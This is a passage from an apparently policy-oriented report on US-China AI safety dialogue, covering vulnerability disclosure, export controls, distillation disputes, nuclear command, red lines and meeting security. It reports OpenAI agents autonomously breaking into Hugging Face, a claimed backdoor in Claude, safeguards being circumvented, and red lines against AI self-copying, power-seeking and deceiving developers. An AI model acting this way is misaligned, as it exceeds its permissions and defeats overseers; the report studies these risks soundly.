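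The case of Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to record events, shows how the rules put pressure on Chinese engineers. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a serious flaw in Log4j and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the program. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The internet company Cloudflare later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaw on 1 December, before Apache released the fix.

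The United States and the United Kingdom do not disclose every flaw either. When their agencies find one, both countries have procedures for deciding whether to tell the maker or keep it for intelligence work. But the Chinese rules also require private companies to report flaws to the state.

A joint project could work within these limits if nobody discussed unrepaired software flaws at meetings. Chinese and American researchers would report flaws directly to the affected software's maintainers, who could remove duplicates and decide which flaws to repair first. The meetings would cover how to fund maintainers, how to check repairs written by AI and how long to wait before publishing details. Before reporting a flaw in a Chinese company's product, an American should assume that the Chinese government will soon know about it. Developers should also remember that a sudden increase in serious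 reports reveals how good a new model is at finding flaws.

The project should begin with software that neither country regards as its own. Both governments have used security warnings against each other's AI products, so an engineer has reason to keep quiet about a flaw if reporting it could get a colleague's product banned. Xiao says that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, citing data security among other risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

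### China's position on open access

The Chinese government has expressed concern about misuse for years. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to prevent malicious use, and the chair's statement urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. But China also wants AI to spread. Its Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. A country may reasonably ask who decides which developers count as "reckless developers elsewhere".

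Guest and Williams suggest discussing how to share AI's benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities. For example, a developing country could get access to a medical model but not the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Participants could work out such arrangements without revealing anything about their countries' strongest systems.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone, including criminals, can download them, remove the safeguards and use them where no developer can see. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless think it would be a mistake for the United States to press China to restrict them. China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the US government itself encouraged open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Open models also help defenders. According to Xiao, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke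 into Hugging Face.

Beijing has since proposed limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would require licences to export the weights and core technology of some large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rules:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least two trillion weights;
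- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it sets. Four of the released Chinese models had passed the second threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering covered technologies immediately.

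According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry justified the draft partly by warning that non-state actors could acquire technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own. This resembles the American argument for non-proliferation. But ChinaTalk's analysts judged that the rules on frontier models served mainly to protect intellectual property. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the wider proposal also covers solar and biomedical technology, which suggests that commercial advantage played a part.

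The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would do little about models that criminals can already download. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports connected with open-source development. ChinaTalk noted that companies might rush to publish large models before the rules became final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces. The draft thus treats using a model as less sensitive than having its weights, which is also the idea behind structured access.

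Experts can discuss how to make open models safer without asking anyone to stop publishing them. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and other institutions removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and was hard to teach the missing material afterwards, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Chinese and American developers could compare their experiences of using this published method. They shouldn't exchange lists of the documents they removed, because the lists would show a terrorist what to read.

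### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train an Alibaba model further, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to develop competing models.

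At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting a model's answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month Bessent threatened sanctions. In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory, and China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted on it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry added that some American companies had admitted distilling Chinese models. It was still willing to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

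The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Experts at a meeting could not settle the disagreement without examining the companies' private training records.

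The dispute over copying models by collecting their answers, like the one over chip controls, is mainly between the US and China. But structured access has a weakness here, because a criminal who can't steal a model's weights might copy some of its skills the same way. American participants can't safely explain how their companies detect the practice. If an engineer mentions that her company investigates accounts that ask more than 10,000 questions a day, a collector who wants a million answers a day can spread the questions over 100 accounts. Participants could usefully discuss where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins. Chinese developers have reportedly asked their own regulator for guidance on this.

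### Nuclear institutions as models

Guest and Williams suggest discussing whether AI needs institutions like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA inspects nuclear material to check that states have not diverted it to weapons, and helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and energy. This model might suit China because countries that accept the restrictions get benefits in return.

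Nuclear inspectors can account for material by measuring it. If a plant should have 100 kilograms of plutonium but has 92, they know that 8 are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA estimates a state needs for a first bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. An AI agency could inspect security or count chips, but it could not confirm by taking inventory that no copy had been stolen.

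An AI agency would also have to decide whether to inspect the leading countries. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the United Kingdom and China accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. China accepts this unequal treatment for nuclear weapons, but a similar exemption for AI would be hard to reconcile with its call for equal rights.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is less ambitious. Its 48 member governments, which include all three countries, publish common lists of sensitive exports but issue their own licences. When one refuses a sale, it tells the others so that the buyer can't go to another supplier. An AI version would need only the few countries that produce the strongest models and would not create a global regulator. It might therefore be easier to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI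 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The group also has limits. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, as China has done with India's application to join. Guest and Williams note that the United States accuses China of breaking its non-proliferation obligations through nuclear exports to Pakistan. A suppliers' group for AI could not restrict access to model weights that anyone can already download.

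An unofficial group could begin by comparing US and Chinese proposals for controlling model weights. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that controlled the weights of some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it withdrew the rule that May. China's draft uses the same threshold, and both texts exempt published weights. Experts could ask which dangerous models each text would miss, such as a small model trained specially for biology. They could also draft a procedure for DNA synthesis companies to warn one another about refused orders, with rules to protect innocent customers' names.

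The shared list and the refusal notice have the advantage of not requiring a treaty. Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. A new headquarters would also raise the question of who hosts it. China has already launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xiao says some in Washington see as a rival to an American-led initiative. The list and the notice could work outside both the Chinese organization and the American-led initiative.

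## Agreed prohibitions and human control of nuclear weapons

Two governments can agree on a prohibition without writing a treaty or founding an organisation. Presidents Biden and Xi did so in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had already taken the same position in unofficial talks. Researchers have since proposed other red lines (AI behaviours or uses that the parties agree should never be allowed), but most are harder to define without discussing sensitive technology.

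### What the experts worked out

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams used invented crises to discuss nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the scenarios, described them in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants. Later, Americans and Chinese played war games on mixed teams to see how a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon might escalate a conventional war. Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had the accident. This also helped protect secrets, because players could talk about an imaginary army's equipment instead of their own.

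The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences still revealed what each side considered most dangerous. The teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos made it harder to excuse cutting corners by claiming that the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway.

The teams' most visible product is a pair of glossaries, one from each side. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), draws on government publications where possible but is not presented as official. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, all about risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

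The American entry for "meaningful human control" has three requirements. The operator must make an informed, conscious decision, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be trained to control a properly tested weapon. An officer who approves every recommendation on her screen within two seconds would not meet the first requirement.

Some entries are precise but of little practical use. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Twenty percent is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so an event that permanently harmed 50 million Chinese people would not qualify unless it met the infrastructure or environment threshold. The definition reveals nothing about anyone's AI, but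 it would be a poor trigger for an emergency call.

Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) also divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, a distinction missing from the American glossary. Negotiators who wanted to keep AI away from "offensive weapons" would first have to agree on which weapons those are.

### What the leaders said in Lima

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the two men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also calls for prudence in developing military AI but sets no limit. An official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn.

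Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, but called the statement a basic principle to build on (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The United States had already gone further on its own in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration repeated its position shortly before Lima. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so a country could let an AI system detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and still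 keep the promise as long as a person made the final choice.

### How much the unofficial talks contributed

The public record establishes only that Brookings announced the teams' position before the leaders adopted it.

Participants have claimed more than this, to varying degrees. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said in January 2025 that the group was proud that the leaders had endorsed the principle, but he did not say that the group had caused it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because the teams had announced their position on nuclear weapons months before they published the glossaries in August 2024. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection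 from the Tsinghua centre, Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he gave no example.

Sullivan did not mention unofficial talks when he explained the statement. He said only that the governments did not have this agreement when the leaders met in California a year earlier, and left reporters to "fill in the gaps". Official work is one plausible explanation for the agreement, since Kimmel mentions that the two governments took up nuclear command and control in 2024.

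Washington already had the policy, so if the talks made a difference, they must have influenced Beijing. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a declaration in Seoul that, by the reporter's description, ruled out using AI in nuclear launches. Chinese experts may have told their government that the Americans would accept narrower wording, but only Chinese officials could confirm this. They have little reason to do so, because the deniability that Edelman praised on the Brookings podcast also hides any influence the talks had.

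### Why the topic leaked little

People can discuss who should make a decision without describing the equipment that carries it out. Neither side had to explain how its warning satellites work, how an order reaches a submarine or where it already uses AI. The worry about machines starting a nuclear war was also decades old, so raising it did not suggest that either side had made a new discovery.

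A more detailed agreement would be riskier to discuss. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to break weapon systems and crises down into steps and identify the risks in each. Doing this for real systems would require disclosing which steps a computer already performs and what might cause it to make errors, and a rival could use that information in an attack.

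Experts could do much of this work for an imaginary country. If its missile warnings came 15 minutes before impact, and it needed 5 minutes to assess a warning and 3 to send an order, its leader would have 7 minutes to decide. Using AI to cut the assessment to 1 minute would give her 11. A ban on AI at that step could leave her with less control in practice, unless the faster assessment were also less reliable. The participants could debate this trade-off without mentioning a real warning system.

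### Reaffirmed only in part

Sullivan said he had no assurance that the Trump administration would uphold the Lima statement. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The Lima statement is in writing, but it is narrower than the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November, which covers every major military action. A nuclear strike would surely count as one, but AsiaOne's report of his remarks does not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has said what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

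The Chinese account of Shenzhen left out military limits, though probably not because Beijing opposes them. China's defence ministry has said separately that relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World.

Sun suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle. Britain and France made their commitment in 2022, so persuading Russia would be harder. He would also extend the principle to other strategic weapons and let Track 2 groups begin working out which ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or worsen a war were lacking. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have years of practice in writing such scenarios.

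### The IDAIS red lines

The IDAIS scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five red lines for AI systems. The wording below follows IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and Silicon UK's report.

| No AI system should… | What people can agree without technical detail | What they would need to define a breach |
|---|---|---|
| copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | A named person must approve each step | How much of its research a company has handed over to AI |
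| unduly increase its power and influence | An agent must stay within its permissions | Examples of what agents have tried to acquire |
| substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Developers must test for this before release | Which steps are hardest, and how models score on them |
| carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious | How well the model hacks, and with how little help |
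| deceive its creators about its likelihood of crossing another line | Developers must not rely on a model's own account | How developers detect deception |

Each of the five can be stated in a sentence, but most of them, unlike the Lima promise, concern what a system can do rather than what people do. Finding out what a system can do requires testing it, and the tests and results are often sensitive.

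Experts could disagree about what counts as "substantial" help under the weapons prohibition. Suppose 100 untrained volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon. Four succeed with a search engine and eight with an AI model. The model doubles the success rate, yet 92 people still fail. Experts can use invented numbers like these to agree on a definition. But choosing a realistic step requires knowledge of weapons, and a developer that reports its model came just under the limit reveals how capable the model is.

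The cyberattack line is easier to make precise. OpenAI's agents acted on their own when they broke into Hugging Face, since no one had told them to. Whether they crossed the line depends on how large a loss counts as serious. An unofficial group could propose a sum, such as $10 million, and test it against published incidents. The group would still not know which models could cause such a loss but have not done so.

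A group could avoid some of these difficulties by restating red lines for AI systems as promises that people make. For example, companies could promise that no model will change its own weights unless a named employee has approved the change. An auditor could check the approvals without learning how the model works. The promise would not stop a model from copying itself in secret, so developers would still need to test whether it can.

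The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, which falls well short of a commitment. FAR.AI, the non-profit that published this account, also supported the meeting.

The scientists returned to the subject at their meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. In their statement, they called for red lines on AI systems' behaviour that countries can verify, taking into account both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Tests of a system's tendencies are safer to share than tests of its abilities, but the scientists' definition includes both.

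Two months later a wider campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits. The Future Society helped found the campaign, and its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers human rights and justice as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Americans and Chinese could discuss a red line on human rights without any technical detail, but they would be unlikely to agree on one.

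### A promise that did not hold

A sceptic could say that such promises leak nothing because they oblige nobody to do anything. Xi and President Obama's September 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft is good evidence for this view. It did not cover spying for national security, so whether a theft broke the pledge depended on why it was done.

Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of an American jet engine. The design could help the Chinese air force, an airliner manufacturer or both. American investigators may be able to trace the intrusion, but they can't see why the hackers wanted the design.

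The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so other causes must explain at least part of it. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge.

Human control of nuclear weapons is just as hard to observe from outside, since satellites can't show whether a person or a program made a decision. But the temptation to cheat is much weaker, because a government that lets a machine launch its missiles endangers itself, whereas a stolen design is worth money. The temptation could grow if a government feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons before it could respond. Qi warns that AI may increase this fear by helping the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces.

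### What a promise is worth before anyone can check it

A declared limit can help people inside a government. An officer ordered to automate a launch decision can object that the president has publicly ruled it out. Other countries can use the limit too. Britain obtained its own version of the cyber pledge from China in October 2015, and the G20 countries adopted similar language the next month. When Britain and the United States blamed Chinese hackers for a large campaign of commercial theft in December 2018, Britain could say that China had broken a promise. The pledge had not prevented the theft, but it made the theft harder for China to pass off as ordinary spying.

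Shared terms are also useful earlier, while negotiators are still drafting the promise. Kimmel points out that when Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. Negotiators can use parallel glossaries to find such differences before anyone signs.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, prefers to concentrate on technical safety, where he thinks common ground is easier to find. He draws this lesson from the cyber negotiations, in which governments spent years on norms of responsible behaviour that nobody could verify, so each side accused the other of breaking them. Discussing technical safety would involve some of the sensitive detail that a simple promise avoids, but experts can first use open models to develop ways of checking compliance.

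Until such checks exist, a government should not relax its own precautions just because a rival has made a promise. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons without providing for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

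## Legal limits and rules for the meeting

If an American engineer explains an unpublished training method to a Chinese colleague over dinner in Boston, the conversation may count as an export under US law. She may not need a licence, but she should check beforehand. Britain and China have different rules, so one participant could lawfully say something that would be a crime for another to say.

### American export rules

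The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to technology as well as goods. Technology means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Technology can be released in conversation. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign persons, so an engineer may be free to tell a Chinese citizen with a green card something she would need a licence to tell a Chinese visitor.

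The regulations don't cover published information. Information counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a library, a website or an open conference, and share it freely. Presenting a result at a private meeting doesn't count as publishing it, because the organisers choose who attends. A participant who wants to discuss a new result should therefore post the paper publicly before the meeting, if her employer agrees.

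The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. A university researcher can usually discuss such results before publication, as long as she intends to publish them. A company engineer whose employer keeps its methods secret can't rely on this exclusion. The exclusion also doesn't cover everything used in the research, so an academic who borrowed a company's confidential code may discuss her findings but not share the code.

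Technology that falls under the regulations often needs no licence. The need for a licence depends on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going and who will receive it. The list covers technology for making advanced chips but has no general entry for unpublished methods of training or testing AI.

Whether sharing information requires a licence can depend more on the recipient's employer than on the subject. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations with which sharing even unlisted American technology usually requires a licence. It added the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March, a year after the academy had helped to organise the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. Published information remains exempt, whoever receives it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, national guidance for academics already includes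 assessing a foreign partner's military links, and may include checking sanctions lists and the Entity List. They found the equivalent procedures for cooperation between governments opaque.

A January 2025 rule added an entry for model weights to the list, but the Trump administration decided that May not to enforce the rule. The entry formally stayed on the list until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on the remote use of advanced chips took effect, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company would still usually need a licence to send closed weights to an organisation on the Entity List.

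The new rule could affect a shared computing cluster. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A small cluster for safety research would fall well below this, but the data centre's other Chinese customers count towards the same total. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

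### The June 2026 suspension

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Such a letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

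The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details that would let an outsider judge.

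On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the export controls on Mythos 5 only. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. But MacCarthy and Schonander reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users in mid-July.

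It is still doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible, but Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with much effort. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government backed down a week later, which left open whether it could issue another order.

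Organisers should be careful with live demonstrations. Under the theory behind the June letter, an American who lets a Chinese guest type a question into a restricted model has exported the model. Presenters can show published examples instead. The letters are confidential, so organisers can't look up whether a participant's employer has received one. Company staff should ask their own lawyers shortly before they travel.

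### British law

Britain controls the transfer of listed technology abroad, including by email or by describing it over the telephone. It has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule, so describing listed technology to a Chinese visitor in Oxford is not normally an export. The main exception is information for weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Britain added some quantum and semiconductor technologies to its controls, but not AI models. The government can also require a licence for unlisted technology that may be meant for military use in China.

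British export law exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The research exemption is narrower than the American one because the work must aim mainly at new knowledge rather than a practical goal. A study of why models deceive people might qualify, but a tool for detecting such deception might not.

The National Security Act 2023 is more likely to matter in a conversation. Under section 2, anyone who obtains or discloses a trade secret without authorisation, either on behalf of a foreign power or intending to benefit one, can go to prison for up to 14 years. The secret can be privately owned, but it must have commercial value that publicity would reduce, and its owner must reasonably be expected to protect it. British testers hold the test results of unreleased models in confidence, and those results could meet this description. Section 1 covers information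 to which the government restricts access for the country's safety or interests. Anyone who discloses it for a foreign power and with a harmful purpose can be sentenced to life in prison.

A tester who accidentally reveals a number, and has no arrangement with a foreign state or wish to help one, would probably commit neither offence, though she might break her contract. The Act also covers conduct in collaboration with a foreign power, so British participants should take more legal advice before a joint project with a Chinese ministry than before a discussion with independent academics.

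British research-security guidance is mostly advisory. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre run a campaign called Trusted Research. It advises academics to check a partner's links to a foreign military, settle who will own the results and protect their devices when they travel. Since 2021 a government team has also advised universities on particular partnerships. An independent convener can follow the same advice but has to arrange the checks that a university's research office would normally do.

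### Chinese law and travel

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on 1 May 2024. State secrets can include scientific, technological and economic matters, and the revision added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if a public body's staff leaked them. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are unclassified. A foreigner can't easily tell which unpublished documents these laws protect. Asking a Chinese colleague for internal slides could put both people in danger, so organisers should let Chinese participants choose their own sources and not press them for more.

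Chinese export rules cover technology that moves abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Since 2020 the official catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The Export Control Law of the same year also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The October 2026 draft on large models would extend China's controls to their weights and core technology. Chinese engineers who attend an invitation-only seminar at a closed American laboratory may therefore soon need to check as much as their hosts do.

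People who handle state secrets need permission to leave China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The government did not publish these instructions, so outsiders can't tell how many people they affected or whether they still apply.

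Such limits are a practical reason to meet in China or a third country. They also mean that an American should expect her remarks to reach Chinese officials, even if everyone at the meeting is a private citizen, because Chinese visitors may have to report them.

### Rules that organisers can set

Some protective practices have a record in other talks, while others are still proposals.

| Practice | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Record |
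|---|---|---|---|
| Papers based on public sources | Secrets in written material | Answers to questions about the papers | Used for much of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries |
| Agenda fixed in advance | Improvised topics that hint at new abilities | How long people dwell on an item | Reported for the official round due in November 2026 |
| Briefing before, debriefing after | Careless remarks and false impressions | Deliberate leaks | Used for US nuclear-laboratory staff; proposed for AI talks |
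| Non-attribution | Fear of being quoted | What listeners do with the information | Common in policy meetings |
| Technical staff without access to unreleased models | Secrets about those models | Older secrets, and what colleagues have told them | Proposed |
| Separate sessions for sensitive matters | Details that only some participants may hear | Talk over dinner | Proposed for unofficial AI talks; allied governments test models together in private |

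Non-attribution is the most familiar practice, but it does the least to stop leaks. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. This encourages former officials to criticise their own governments, but it also encourages engineers to say more than they should, and the rule allows listeners to use any training method they hear about. Organisers can keep the rule for frank discussion of policy, but they should also ban sharing non-public technical information.

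A briefing works better if it includes practice. A colleague can ask the engineer the questions she is likely to hear until she can decline without hinting at the answer. The US Energy Department has long briefed nuclear-laboratory staff before trips to sensitive countries and debriefed them afterwards. The debriefings that Guest and Williams proposed for AI talks could also reveal what the other side wanted to know. If four participants separately report the same question about how a company trains its agents, the organisers can see a pattern that none of the four would have noticed alone.

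A separate session protects sensitive information only if it excludes the people who shouldn't learn it. American and British testers could meet alone, under their existing agreements, before a joint session with Chinese colleagues. A smaller session with engineers from all three countries would make the conversation more detailed and increase the risk of a leak. If the three groups need to compare sensitive facts, the organisers should refer the question to their governments, which can authorise a disclosure.

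### Who should attend

In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) say that most participants in AI Track 2 talks have been foreign-policy and military professionals. Sun, who is at the Tsinghua centre, and Xu want more scientists and company experts to take part, arguing that they can spot technical problems earlier and move the discussion from geopolitics to solutions. They give no count of participants and don't weigh these benefits against the risk of leaks. Their point still holds for a subject like test reliability, which requires technical expertise.

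Company scientists know the most about current systems, so they can also reveal the most. Their employers may not want them to attend, for fear that they will disclose what the company has achieved internally. Former officials usually know much less about how a model works but more about why agreements fail. They may also remember classified facts about their country's weapons or intelligence, which they must protect long after leaving office.

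Between these two groups are academics who study open-weight models, and engineers who have left a company. The engineers need some care, because some of the secrets they know stay sensitive longer than others. A test score from a year ago may describe a model that several competitors have since overtaken, while a good method for collecting training data may still work. An engineer can also still be bound by a confidentiality agreement after leaving the job.

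Organisers should choose participants to suit each agenda item. For an incident notice, they could invite a former crisis official and someone who has handled computer intrusions, neither of whom needs to know how the latest model was trained. Joint work on a power meter requires hardware engineers, but they can be people who work with older chips. Only a discussion of how today's strongest systems fail requires staff from the companies that build them, and those staff can prepare from their employers' published reports.

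Serving officials bring authority to a Track 1.5 meeting, and may notice sooner than a scientist when a conversation has become too sensitive. They also make everyone more careful, since listeners may take an official's remark as policy. A convener who wants both frankness and authority could let the experts work alone on the first day and invite officials to hear their conclusions on the second. IDAIS did something similar with its red lines in Beijing.

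### Espionage against participants

A participant's phone or laptop can expose sensitive information even when the meeting's topic is safe. Someone who attends a meeting about DNA screening may carry a laptop with access to her company's internal network, and an intelligence service may be more interested in the laptop than in her talk.

Intelligence services can use speaking invitations and academic conferences to reach their targets. In 2017 an engineer at the American company GE Aviation accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who used a false name and claimed to work for a science association. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. The journalist Daniel Golden reported in *Spy Schools*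 (2017) that the CIA had staged academic conferences abroad to reach Iranian nuclear scientists and persuade them to defect.

Researchers can also be arrested. China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst at the International Crisis Group, in December 2018 and accused him of spying. It held him for more than 1,000 days and released him in September 2021, within hours of Canada releasing Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. His case shows why some participants prefer to meet in a third country. The reported Chinese travel advice reflected the same fear of arrest in the United States.

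Participants can reduce the danger by travelling with a borrowed laptop that holds only the meeting papers and connects to no company system. They should keep it with them, since a hotel safe offers little protection from a state. Organisers can help by checking who each guest is and keeping the attendee list private.

The risk can continue after the meeting ends. Xu's requests for technical documents came about seven months after the Nanjing talk, so a single debriefing on the engineer's return would not have revealed them. Employers should ask attendees again some months later whether anyone from the meeting has contacted them.

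## How the topics compare in value and political feasibility

Besides setting careful rules to make a meeting safer, organisers have to decide which topics deserve the time. The table below compares the six agenda items and lists what the two governments had done about each by late November 2026.

| Item | What people can say safely | What should stay out | Main leak path | Official uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
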